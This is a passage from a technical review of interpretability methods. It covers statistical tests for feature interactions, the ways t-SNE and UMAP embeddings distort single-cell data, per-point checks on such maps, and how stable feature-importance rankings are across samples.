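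The first two columns of results below come from data with 50 features and either no interactions or three. The next two cover ten benchmark functions with 30 features. The last column uses data with 50 features and one interaction, where each of the two interacting features has a noisy copy. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of reported pairs that are false.

| Method | Runs reporting a pair when none exists | FDP, three interactions | FDP, benchmark | True pairs found, benchmark | FDP, noisy copies |
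|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, boosted trees | 10% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 62% | 0.67 |
| LENS, neural network | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 66% | 0.03 |
| DIAMOND, boosted trees | 90% | 0.18 | 0.07 | 31% | 0.35 |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 65% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 29% | 0.12 |
| H² with refits | 100% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 96% | 0.99 |
| iLOCO, full refits | 45% | 0.98 | 0.67 | 60% | 0.99 |
| FAST | 30% | 0.85 | 0.51 | 90% | 0.48 |

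Gao and Sun are testing their own method, and some of their choices favour it. They chose the 2% minimum in pilot runs so that LENS would do well on additive data and on the design with three interactions. The pilot runs used the same kinds of data as the final tests, with different random seeds.

The other methods also have different aims. FAST looks for pairs that improve predictions, and a pair term can do that by correcting a badly fitted main effect. DIAMOND was set to allow a false discovery proportion (FDP) of 0.2. Its results with three interactions and on the benchmark met that target, but its results on additive data clearly did not. $H^2$ with refits needed a normal approximation because 100 refits can't produce p-values small enough to remain significant after correction for 1,225 pairs. Gao and Sun estimate that keeping three pairs without the approximation would take about 63,000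 refits, or five days of computing. LENS needs two trained models and about four minutes.

LENS is designed to exclude interactions smaller than 2% of the function's standard deviation, and 40 of the 104 true pairs in the benchmark fall below this minimum. Of the other 64, LENS found 91% with boosted trees and all with neural networks, while DIAMOND found 45% to 47%. Using LENS's own minimum as the cut-off may favour LENS, but with a cut-off of 1% it still found about twice as many true pairs as DIAMOND.

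The method also trains on only a third of the rows, so it needs a large enough dataset. With the full insurance data, it kept 12 pairs on average, which gave an additive model 90% of the improvement available from all 36. With 20,000 policies per model, it kept between six and seven. On two credit datasets, where interactions added little accuracy, it kept two and five pairs on average, and the pairs it kept changed from split to split.

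### Correlated stand-ins

LENS failed on the data with noisy copies when the model was boosted trees. The outcome depended on the product of two features, and each feature had a copy that correlated with it at 0.9. In 19 of 20 runs, LENS reported the true pair and two false pairs in which a copy replaced an original feature, so the false discovery proportion was 0.67. With neural networks and up to 50 features, it reported only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs.

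The false pairs were real interactions in the boosted trees, because some trees in both models had split on a copy of a feature instead of the original. The second model reproduced the resulting pattern at about a seventh of the true pair's strength. Requiring a higher minimum strength removes these false pairs, but also removes true interactions that are equally weak. When Gao and Sun raised the minimum to 10% of the predictions' standard deviation, they removed almost all of the false pairs, but also 84% of the benchmark interactions above the 2% cut-off. Replication can rule out patterns that come from noise in one sample, but it can't show which of two correlated features belongs in the interaction.

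### Main effects and interactions are not unique

Correlation also makes it unclear how much of a function is interaction in the first place. The usual framework is *functional ANOVA*, which writes a prediction function as a sum of terms for single features, pairs and larger groups:

$$f(x) = g_0 + \sum_j g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} g_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \dots$$

Without further rules, these terms are arbitrary, because an analyst could move half of $g_1(x_1)$ into $g_{12}(x_1,x_2)$ without changing any prediction. For independent features, the standard rule makes the decomposition unique by requiring every term to average to zero over each of its own features. For dependent features, Herbinger and colleagues cite a relaxed condition by Hooker (2007) that also gives a unique decomposition. But different rules can give very different decompositions of the same function.

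Take $f = x_1x_2$, where both features follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9. Partial dependence replaces one feature without regard to the other. Since each feature averages zero, both single-feature curves are flat, so the whole function is interaction and $H^2$ on a grid is 1. However, the same function can be written as

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1-x_2)^2$$

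The first two terms are main effects. In real rows $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal, so the last term has a variance of only 0.02, compared with 1.81 for the whole function. Under Hooker's condition, which requires the interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of either feature alone, the interaction accounts for only 1.1% of the variance.

This resembles the choice between marginal and conditional replacement. Someone who plans to change $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed needs to know about the product. A scientist asking whether the data show an interaction should know that two separate curves would fit almost as well. If the features were exact copies, no data could distinguish the product from a sum of two squares.

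### Interactions in the model and in the data

A model can contain interactions that the data-generating process lacks, even when features are independent. The tree with three leaves is one example. Oh measured the effect by computing Shapley interaction scores for a purely additive function and for models trained on noisy data from it. The scores for the true function were zero, but the largest scores for the trained models were about 4% of the output's standard deviation for random forests and boosted trees, and about 1% for neural networks. An explanation that reports these interactions describes the model correctly but would mislead a reader who wants to learn about the process.

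Interaction statistics can also miss real interactions. A partial dependence surface averages over the other features, so opposite interactions in two groups can cancel. If the outcome is $x_1x_2x_3$ and each of the three features averages zero, all three pairs look additive. Regional effect plots can reveal some of these cases by treating the groups separately.

An interaction reported on one outcome scale may also be absent on another, even for the same model and the same rows. If smoking doubles a predicted risk of 10% for one person and 30% for another, it adds 10 percentage points for the first and 30 for the second, which is an interaction. On a logarithmic scale, it adds the same amount for both, so there is no interaction. Gao and Sun analysed the insurance data on the scale of log claim rates, and Inglis and colleagues used log-odds for the cancer model.

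### When a neural network can recover an interaction

Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, ask when the data determine an interaction at all. They study a neural network that forecasts time series. Its forecast for variable $i$ is

$$\hat x_i = \beta_i + \sum_j f_{ij}(x_j)\prod_{k} g_{ijk}(x_k)$$

where $x_j$ and $x_k$ stand for the recent values of other variables. Each $f_{ij}$ is the basic effect of variable $j$, and each $g_{ijk}$ is a positive multiplier, called a gate, through which variable $k$ strengthens or weakens that effect. If a gate varies, a reader will conclude that $k$ modifies the effect of $j$.

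They first prove that this conclusion can be unjustified. Suppose two candidate modifiers always satisfy $x_l = \alpha x_k$, and their gates are proportional to $e^{ax_k}$ and $e^{bx_l}$. The product of the gates is then proportional to $e^{(a+\alpha b)x_k}$. Any values of $a$ and $b$ with the same $a + \alpha b$ give the same forecasts, including values that assign the whole modification to one variable or the other, so more data from the same source can't distinguish between them.

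Kuskova and colleagues then prove that the basic effects and gates are unique under certain conditions. Each gate must average 1, and the model must not list gates that do nothing. Every combination of the variables' values must be possible within the range of the data, which allows correlated variables but excludes exact copies of a variable. Finally, the contributions of different variables must not be able to reproduce one another. This last condition holds if the variables are independent and no variable appears in more than one contribution. They also prove a weaker result for modifiers shared between contributions, which identifies which variables modify an effect. It needs further assumptions, and a variable with its own basic effect still can't modify another variable's effect. Many real systems probably violate that restriction. The proof also concerns the exact distribution, so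 it doesn't establish how much data a network needs.

In a simulation that met the conditions, the network identified both true modifiers in none of the five runs with 1,000 time steps, in four of the five with 5,000, and in all five with 25,000 or more. With 25,000 steps but a correlation of 0.99 between the two modifiers, it failed in all ten runs.

Kuskova and colleagues suggest a check before training, the *effective rank* of the candidate modifiers. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of their recent values, it is

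$$r = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

This measure roughly counts the independent directions in which the data vary. For two features with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, it equals $2/(1+\rho^2)$, which is 2 without correlation, 1.1 at a correlation of 0.9 and 1 for exact copies. A low value is a warning that the features may be dependent, but a high value does not rule out dependence, because the measure detects only linear relationships. In the earlier example, $U$ and $U^2$ would get the maximum of 2 if scaled to the same variance, although $U$ determines $U^2$ exactly.

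They therefore also train the network twice with different random seeds and compare the results. In air-quality data from Beijing, the effective rank was above 4, and temperature was the top modifier of nitrogen dioxide's effect on ozone at all four stations studied. In a panel of development indicators, the effective rank was also high, but the top modifier of the effect of resource rents on economic growth differed between the two seeds. In data on the volatility of eight stock indices, the effective rank was below 2, and the top modifier was the same for both seeds only 44% of the time. Yet within a single network trained on the stock data, the top modifier typically scored 1.9 to 5.8 times as high as the runner-up. A large gap between the top two modifiers in one model is therefore poor evidence that the same interaction would rank first in a second model.

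## Two-dimensional embeddings and what they distort

Importance scores and interaction statistics describe the columns of a table, while an embedding maps its rows. Biologists use embeddings heavily because single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, too many values to read directly. They tend to interpret clumps on the map as cell types, wide gaps as large differences and stray dots as unusual cells. t-SNE and UMAP, the two most popular methods, often do separate cell types, but the gaps and stray dots on their maps are poor evidence of large differences or unusual cells.

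### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, converts distances into probabilities of being neighbours, once for the data and once for the map. It then moves the points on the map until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. The formulas below follow Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, with $d_{ij}$ for the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in the data.

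The first step gives each point $i$ a probability of choosing each other point $j$ as its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ controls how far the point looks for neighbours. The user doesn't set it directly but chooses a *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. Formally, perplexity is $2^{H}$, where $H = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$ is the entropy of the probabilities. A point that divides its probability equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives the chosen perplexity, so points in crowded regions get a small width and isolated points a large one. It then averages the two directions, with $n$ for the number of points:

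$$P_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

On the map, where point $i$ has position $y_i$, the probabilities come from a different curve:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve, from Student's t-distribution, falls much more slowly with distance than the first one. Points at a moderate distance in the data can therefore move far apart on the map, which makes room for clusters that would otherwise overlap. Finally, the algorithm starts from an initial map and moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

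$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i\neq j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

Close neighbours have a large $P_{ij}$, so separating them on the map adds a lot to the sum. A distant pair's own term stays small wherever the two points are on the map, because its $P_{ij}$ is tiny. Distances between clusters therefore have little influence on the result.

In one example, four cells form two pairs. The cells in each pair are 1 unit apart, and every cell is 10 units from both cells of the other pair. With a perplexity of 1.5, each cell's neighbor probabilities are 0.896 for its partner and 0.052 for each of the other two cells. The best map puts the two cells of each pair at the same point and the two points 4.03 units apart. $Q$ then equals $P$ and the divergence is zero, even though the map shows the distance within each pair as zero.

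UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) appeared in 2018, ten years after t-SNE. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in two steps. UMAP first links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and weights the links, then arranges the points on a map so that the weights there resemble those in the data. It measures the mismatch by cross-entropy for each pair separately, whereas t-SNE uses probabilities that sum to one over all pairs. Users set the number of neighbours and a minimum distance between points on the map.

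Despite these differences, t-SNE and UMAP both pull neighbours together and push other points apart. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) reports that Böhm and colleagues showed that varying the t-SNE setting that strengthens this attraction produces a range of maps that includes UMAP's.

### Adding 10,000 to every squared distance

Suppose a constant $C$ is added to the squared distance between every two points. Each term in the neighbour probabilities becomes

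$$\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{d_{ij}^2+C}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big) = \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{C}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big)$$

The first factor is the same for every $j$, so it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. At each width, the probabilities are the same as before, so the search for the right perplexity returns the same width. $P$ and the map therefore do not change.

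Real data can have such a shift. It occurs if each of the four cells has an extra column of its own, with the value 70.7 for that cell and 0 for the other three. Any two cells then differ by 70.7 in two of the new columns, which adds 5,000 + 5,000 to their squared distance. The distance within a pair becomes $\sqrt{10{,}001}$ and the distance between pairs becomes $\sqrt{10{,}100}$.

The *silhouette score* measures how much this weakens the clusters. If $a$ is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. A dataset's score is the average over its points. It is 1 for perfectly compact clusters and 0 when there is no separation.

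| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a pair | 1 | 100.005 |
| Distance between pairs | 10 | 100.499 |
| Silhouette score of the data | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| Distance within a pair on the best map | 0 | 0 |
| Distance between pairs on the best map | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| Silhouette score of the map | 1 | 1 |

After the shift, the four cells are almost equally far from one another, yet t-SNE still draws two perfect clusters.

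Bergam and colleagues prove that any dataset, divided in any way into clusters of at least two points, has an "impostor" for every fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The impostor is another dataset whose silhouette score is $\epsilon$ times the original's, yet t-SNE has exactly the same possible maps for both at every perplexity. They built an impostor for a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was nearly indistinguishable from that of the real data.

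The theorem is about how strong clusters are, not whether they exist. A constant shift preserves the order of the distances, so every cell in the impostor has the same nearest neighbours as before. The theorem therefore does not matter to a biologist who only wants to know which cells resemble each other most, but it means that a wide white gap is not evidence of a large biological difference.

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE's invariance to a constant added to every squared distance can also be useful. Independent noise spread thinly over many columns adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE can recover clusters that the noise has almost hidden. The team also tested the common practice of first reducing the data with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. With PCA, the invariance was no longer exact,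 but they still found datasets with similar maps and very different cluster strengths.

UMAP's map of the impostor also looked much like its map of the real cells, although the clusters changed position. This is probably because UMAP subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour before computing the weights, which removes most of a common shift.

### Tiny changes, one extra point and outliers

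The same cancellation makes t-SNE unstable when all points are almost equally far apart. Shifting and rescaling the squared distances in any dataset can bring them arbitrarily close to equal without changing the dataset's map. Bergam and colleagues conclude that any two maps t-SNE can produce, however different, can come from two datasets whose squared distances all agree to within any chosen percentage. In a demonstration with 200 points, differences of about 1% produced strikingly different maps, and UMAP was just as unstable on the same data.

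These are worst cases, in which someone chose the disturbance to do damage. They still matter in practice because distances between points tend to become nearly equal when data has many columns. How stable embeddings are under ordinary resampling and noise is a separate, empirical question.

Adding a single point can also make clusters disappear from a map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the map no longer showed the two clusters. If every column has a variance of 1 within a cluster, two points in the same cluster are about 63 units apart ($\sqrt{2\times 2000}$), but the mean is about 45 units from each of them ($\sqrt{2000}$). The new point is therefore the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and takes much of the probability that t-SNE had assigned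 to pairs of points in the same cluster.

At a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value, all of a point's probability goes to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in this case, adding one point can make the possible maps of a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 identical to those of a dataset with a score of 0. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several such points changed the shape of its clusters considerably.

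Outliers have the opposite problem, because t-SNE places them too close to the other points. However remote a point is, its conditional probabilities over the other points sum to one, so its entries in $P$ sum to at least $1/(2n)$. Its entries in $Q$ shrink towards zero as it moves away from the other points on the map, so the algorithm pulls it back to match $Q$ to $P$.

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the gap between it and the rest of the data by the diameter of the rest. They prove that in a large dataset this ratio can't exceed about 3.3 on any finished t-SNE map, however large it was in the original data. In their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary transactions, while a PCA plot kept most of the frauds separate. UMAP also hid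 outliers and often put them deep inside clusters.

Jeon and colleagues nevertheless rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding outliers, partly because a user study found that people identified outliers better with these methods than with PCA. The two findings are compatible if the maps in the user study placed the outliers away from the other points. A point outside every cluster is worth investigating, but the absence of such points on a map is no evidence that the data have no outliers.

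### Why a flat page runs out of room

Some distortion would remain with any method. Suppose a cell has six close neighbours, none of which are close to each other. A faithful map would place all six within some distance $r$ of the cell and more than $r$ from one another. On a flat page, this is possible for at most five neighbours, because with six, two must lie in directions at most 60 degrees apart from the cell, which puts them at most $r$ apart. In data with thousands of columns, a cell can easily have more than five such neighbours.

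Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) turn this argument into theorems in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. They represent a dataset as a graph that links every pair of neighbours. A map preserves the graph at level $\alpha$ if, for some distance $r$, all neighbours are closer than $r$ and all other pairs are at least $\alpha r$ apart. At $\alpha = 1$, a reader could recover every link from the map, while lower values allow some non-neighbours to be closer together than some neighbours.

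They prove that for almost all graphs with $n$ points, the required number of dimensions grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, even if the map can use any notion of distance and $\alpha$ is small. With straight-line distance and $\alpha=1$, the required number grows in proportion to $n$. The bound is about $n/15$, or several hundred dimensions for 10,000 points.

However, "almost all graphs" here means random graphs in which about half of all pairs are neighbours, whereas maps of cells usually involve a few dozen neighbours per cell. Snoeck and colleagues' separate bound for random graphs in which every point has the same number of neighbours is far weaker. With 30 neighbours per point and $\alpha = 1$, it gives 1.6 dimensions for 10,000 points and about 3 for ten million. They count a flat page as 3 dimensions, so the bound does not rule out a faithful flat map of an ordinary single-cell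 dataset. The theorem establishes that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for ever larger datasets, but the number of neighbours lost in a map of real cells has to be measured.

If a map must leave a clear margin between neighbours and non-neighbours ($\alpha>1$), the required dimension grows with $\log n$ even when the data form clusters and all points within a cluster are neighbours of one another. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues summarise, show that t-SNE separates clusters on the map if they are well enough separated in the data. The two results are consistent because a map can put every cell in the right cluster and still give it the wrong neighbours within that cluster.

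### The elephant dispute

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured these losses on data from mouse brains, mouse embryos and cultured cells. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, so the map kept fewer than 14 of a typical cell's 30 neighbours. Much of the loss occurred in the usual first step, which reduces the genes to about 50 principal components.

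The map distorted larger patterns too. Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types by their distance from each other and found a correlation of at most 0.4 between the rankings on the map and in the gene data. They also picked out small groups of embryo cells in which all the cells were equally far apart. The distances were short in some groups and long in others, but both kinds of group had the same spread on the map.

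Such distortions can change a scientific conclusion. Biologists often merge datasets from different laboratories and use a map to judge whether the cells have mixed properly. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells with each of two methods. Both methods mixed the cells to a similar degree in the gene data, but on the UMAP maps one appeared to have mixed them well and the other hardly at all. Chari and Pachter also warn against using a map to confirm a clustering, because common software packages compute both from the same graph of nearest neighbours.

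In their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange cells in any chosen outline while keeping the distances between cells as accurate as possible. They then compared its elephant-shaped map with maps from t-SNE and UMAP on how well each preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well or better. They concluded that the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP maps are arbitrary and that such maps are "counter-productive" for exploring data.

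Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They therefore added measures of neighbourhoods and clusters, including two based on each cell's ten nearest neighbours:

| | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|
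| Accuracy: how often neighbours on the map have the same cell type | above 90% | below 62% |
| Recall: how many of the original neighbours are still neighbours on the map | 15% to 40% | below 5% |

A cell on a t-SNE or UMAP map therefore keeps an average of 1.5 to 4 of its 10 nearest neighbours, and cells of the same type replace most of the others. This agrees with the heavy losses that Chari and Pachter measured. The low recall and the high accuracy are both correct, because recall counts only the original neighbours, while accuracy depends on the neighbours' cell type.

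The cell-type labels in these datasets came from clustering the same gene data, which could favour methods that exaggerate clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types. This is strong evidence that these maps are less arbitrary than the elephant-shaped embedding.

Lause and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the gene data are a sign that distances in high dimensions are unreliable. The four-cell example suggests that the embedding itself may have raised the scores, since t-SNE gives a silhouette score of 1 there whether the score in the data is 0.9 or 0.005.

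The two sides also disagree about whether reducing the data to two dimensions loses information about cell type. Chari and Pachter predicted each cell's label from its 50 nearest neighbours, and their predictions were consistently less accurate on the two-dimensional map than in higher dimensions. Lause and colleagues used ten neighbours and partly different data, and found that accuracy on the map was similar to or higher than in the gene data. The difference may come from the datasets, the number of neighbours or the labels, some of which recorded drug treatments instead of cell types.

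Both sides accept that flat maps distort distances and that nobody should use their coordinates for later calculations. Lause and colleagues also want researchers to check anything a map suggests against the original data. The two sides disagree about whether to look at a map at the start of an analysis. Lause and colleagues recommend it for checking data quality and forming hypotheses. Chari and Pachter would treat a map as a cartoon to display once the analysis is finished, because an analyst who doesn't yet know the answer can't tell real structure from distortion. The accuracy figures support using a map to suggest groups of cells, as long as the analyst tests those groups on the gene data.

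### How analysts use the maps

Jeon and colleagues examined how far practice follows such advice. They reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, a field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. They sorted the purposes of the maps into seven tasks and used earlier benchmarks and user studies to decide which methods suit each task:

- **t-SNE and UMAP** suit finding a point's neighbours, finding clusters and finding outliers.
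- **PCA and multidimensional scaling**, a method that tries to preserve all distances, suit comparing distances between points, distances between clusters, the density of clusters and the separation of known classes.

Authors usually chose a suitable method for the first group of tasks but often used t-SNE or UMAP for the second group as well. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Others justified t-SNE or UMAP as faithful to the data even when the task depended on distances that these methods don't preserve. The pattern persisted after popular online guides to the pitfalls appeared for t-SNE in 2016 and for UMAP in 2019.

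Interviews with 12 researchers who use such maps suggested some reasons. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get an attractive or easily interpreted map with well-separated clusters, and four of the 12 said they did so without understanding what the settings do. Three chose UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to a less familiar method. One had used it on an adviser's recommendation "without verification", and two had asked a chatbot which method to use. Five of eight experts on these methods blamed software libraries that make t-SNE and UMAP much easier to run than the alternatives.

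There were too few interviews to estimate how common these habits are, and the count of misuse depends on a list of suitable tasks whose treatment of outliers is debatable. But adjusting the settings until clusters appear is a serious problem however common it is, because readers see only the final map. Jeon and colleagues suggest, with some reluctance, that software should choose the method and its settings for a stated task. They admit that analysts could then understand even less of what they are looking at.

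### Checking a map point by point

Several tools estimate which parts of a map to trust, but the oldest measures summarise the whole map. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) describes two from Venna and Kaski. *Trustworthiness* is high if neighbours on the map were already neighbours in the data, and *continuity* is high if neighbours in the data stay together on the map. Improving one tends to worsen the other. A single score also can't show where the map is wrong.

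scDEED, from Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, scores each cell separately:

1. List the half of all cells that are closest to the cell in the data, from nearest to farthest, and write down their distances from it on the map.
2. List the half that are closest on the map, again from nearest to farthest, and write down their distances on the map.
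3. Compute the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Suppose each list has only four entries, and the cell's nearest neighbors on the map are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. If its nearest neighbors in the data are the same cells in the same order, the correlation is 1. If they are instead at distances 9, 1, 8 and 2 on the map, the correlation is −0.44.

scDEED judges whether a score is low by shuffling each gene's values among the cells, which destroys all real similarity, and computing the scores again. It calls a cell "dubious" if its real score is within or below the lowest 5% of the shuffled scores, and "trustworthy" if it is within or above the highest 5%.

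Xia and colleagues applied the method to a published t-SNE map of 24,985 cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal. It marked 4.77% of the cells as dubious. One type of neuron appeared on the map as two separate clusters, and most of the dubious cells were in one of them. Gene expression in the two clusters was almost the same. When Xia and colleagues raised the perplexity from 40 to 230, the value that minimised the number of dubious cells, the two clusters merged and the dubious share fell to 0.51%.

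The fall in that percentage is weak evidence of a better map, because they chose the perplexity to lower it. The agreement with the genes is more convincing. "Trustworthy" is a low standard, since a cell only has to do better than most cells in shuffled data. The score covers half of all cells, so a cell can pass even if it has lost most of its ten nearest neighbours.

Sankaran and colleagues show distortion on the embedding itself. Cartographers draw small circles on a globe and look at how a flat map stretches them into ellipses. The *distortions* package does the same for an embedding. It draws an ellipse at each point to show how much, and in which direction, the embedding stretches or compresses the data there. In one test, they generated two clusters, one ten times as wide as the other. UMAP drew them at about the same size, but the ellipses were smaller in the wider cluster, which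 UMAP had compressed.

The package also checks for breaks in the map, where neighbours in the data are placed far apart. It groups pairs of neighbours by their original distance and flags a point if many of its neighbours are much farther away on the map than is typical for pairs in the same group. In a dataset of 2,683 blood cells it flagged 72, including some natural killer cells whose neighbours were scattered among three cell types. When the researchers started UMAP from random positions instead of its usual ones, the natural killer cells split into two groups on opposite sides of the map. The display showed that the two groups shared many neighbours, so the gap between them was artificial.

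No setting removed every break in the map. On a sample of 2,000 Hydra cells, a perplexity of 80 exaggerated the gaps between common cell types, while a perplexity of 500 closed those gaps but scattered neighbours around the edge of the map. This complicates the advice to choose the perplexity with the fewest dubious cells, because that total can combine an improvement in the centre with a loss at the edge.

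If expected clusters are missing from a map, the cause may be the neighbour graph or the drawing. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) describes a way to check the graph before anything is drawn. For each point, precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to points with the same label, and recall measures how many of the points with that label it is linked to. When these values are low, no drawing based on the graph is likely to show the expected clusters. In the four-cell example, with each pair as a label, every cell has a precision of 0.896 and a recall of 1, so if a map didn't show two clusters, the drawing would be at fault. The check needs labels, so it can't discover unlabelled groups.

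### Answering the question without a general map

Chari and Pachter would replace the all-purpose map with a separate analysis for each question. To find out whether two datasets have mixed, an analyst can count how many of each cell's neighbours in the gene data come from the other dataset. A heatmap of the genes that define each cluster shows why its cells belong together, and a tree diagram can show distances between clusters. None of these analyses requires plotting every cell in two dimensions.

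Where an embedding is still useful, they suggest a *targeted* one, which preserves a property the analyst names in advance, such as the spread within each cell type. It can have more than two dimensions if the question requires them. However, if the method uses cell-type labels to build the embedding, clear separation between the types can't confirm that the labels are right.

Coda and colleagues keep the flat map but split the work that t-SNE does all at once into three steps:

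1. Divide the points into clusters with any clustering method.
2. Embed each cluster on its own, for example with PCA.
3. Move, rotate or reflect the finished clusters as rigid pieces, so that distances between points in different clusters come as close as possible to those in the data.

The clusters may overlap on the page. In one example, ten clusters that were all equally far apart in ten dimensions formed a ring on the page with room for only about four of them side by side. The method therefore lets the analyst multiply all the distances between clusters by a chosen factor, and in this example a factor of 2 removed almost all the overlap. t-SNE also exaggerates the gaps between clusters, but with this method the analyst knows the factor and can report it.

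This method would distinguish the two versions of the four-cell data. With PCA in the second step, it draws the cells of each pair 1 unit apart for the original data and about 100 units apart for the shifted data, because rigid movements preserve distances within a cluster. But the first step can divide a continuous range of cells into clusters, and the stretching factor then puts gaps between them that are not in the data. The analyst would have to compare the clusters in the original measurements before interpreting a gap.

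## How stable explanations are across samples and methods

Theorems show that a tiny change to the data can completely alter a t-SNE map, but not how much explanations vary in ordinary use. Gan and colleagues measured this for importance scores, clusterings and embeddings on 25 public tabular datasets. They asked whether a method gives similar results on different training samples, whether different methods give similar results on the same data, and whether more accurate models have more stable explanations.

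For importance scores, they randomly split each dataset into 70% training and 30% test rows, trained the models, ranked the features, and repeated this 100 times. For clusterings and embeddings, they ran 50 repeats in which they either drew a random 70% of the rows or added random noise to the data.

### How to compare two rankings

Suppose two training samples give these lists of the five most important features for house prices:

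| Rank | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | area | area |
| 2 | distance | age |
| 3 | age | tax |
| 4 | rooms | distance |
| 5 | garden | school |

The lists share three features and contain seven different ones in total, so their *Jaccard similarity* is 3/7, or 0.43. This measure ignores the order within each list. *Average overlap* takes order into account by comparing the top one, the top two and so on up to the top $k$:

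$$\mathrm{AO} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

$A_d$ and $B_d$ are the first $d$ features of each list. For the two lists, average overlap is (1 + 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 3/5)/5, or 0.70. Reversing the second list would lower average overlap to 0.39 but leave the Jaccard similarity at 0.43.

Neither measure corrects for chance. For two random orderings of $p$ features, the expected average overlap of the top $k$ is $(k+1)/2p$. With $k = 10$, which Gan and colleagues used in their main results, this is 0.42 for a wine dataset with 13 features but only 0.0004 for PANCAN, a tumour dataset with 13,244. A score of 0.4 would therefore be no better than chance on the wine dataset, but far above chance on PANCAN.

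To compare clusterings, Gan and colleagues mainly used the *adjusted Rand index*, which measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of rows belongs together, corrected for chance. It is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

### The same method on different samples

Importance rankings were often unstable, and a method that was stable on one dataset could be unstable on another. Rankings from logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients had an average overlap of 0.81 on PANCAN but only 0.22 on DNase, although both are genomic datasets with more columns than rows.

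On DNase, permutation importance for a random forest scored above 0.9, while every other method, including split-based importance for the same forest, stayed below 0.3. Ties may explain this. When a forest has very many features, shuffling one may not change any classifications, so many features can have a permutation importance of exactly zero. If the software lists tied features in column order, much of the top ten will be the same in every repeat, regardless of the data.

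Averaged over the datasets, permutation importance and split-based importance for random forests gave the most stable rankings. Contrary to common advice, simple models such as linear regressions and single decision trees were not consistently more stable. Shapley values and the methods for neural networks were the least stable on average. However, the classification networks were trained for only two passes through the data, and longer training might have helped. Gan and colleagues stopped any method that took more than 12 hours for one repeat, so the averages for permutation importance and Shapley values leave out some of the largest datasets.

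*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports the opposite stability ranking for these two methods. When only the random seed changed, 91% of feature pairs had an unstable order under permutation importance, compared with 41% under TreeSHAP. Which method is more stable may therefore depend on what changes between runs.

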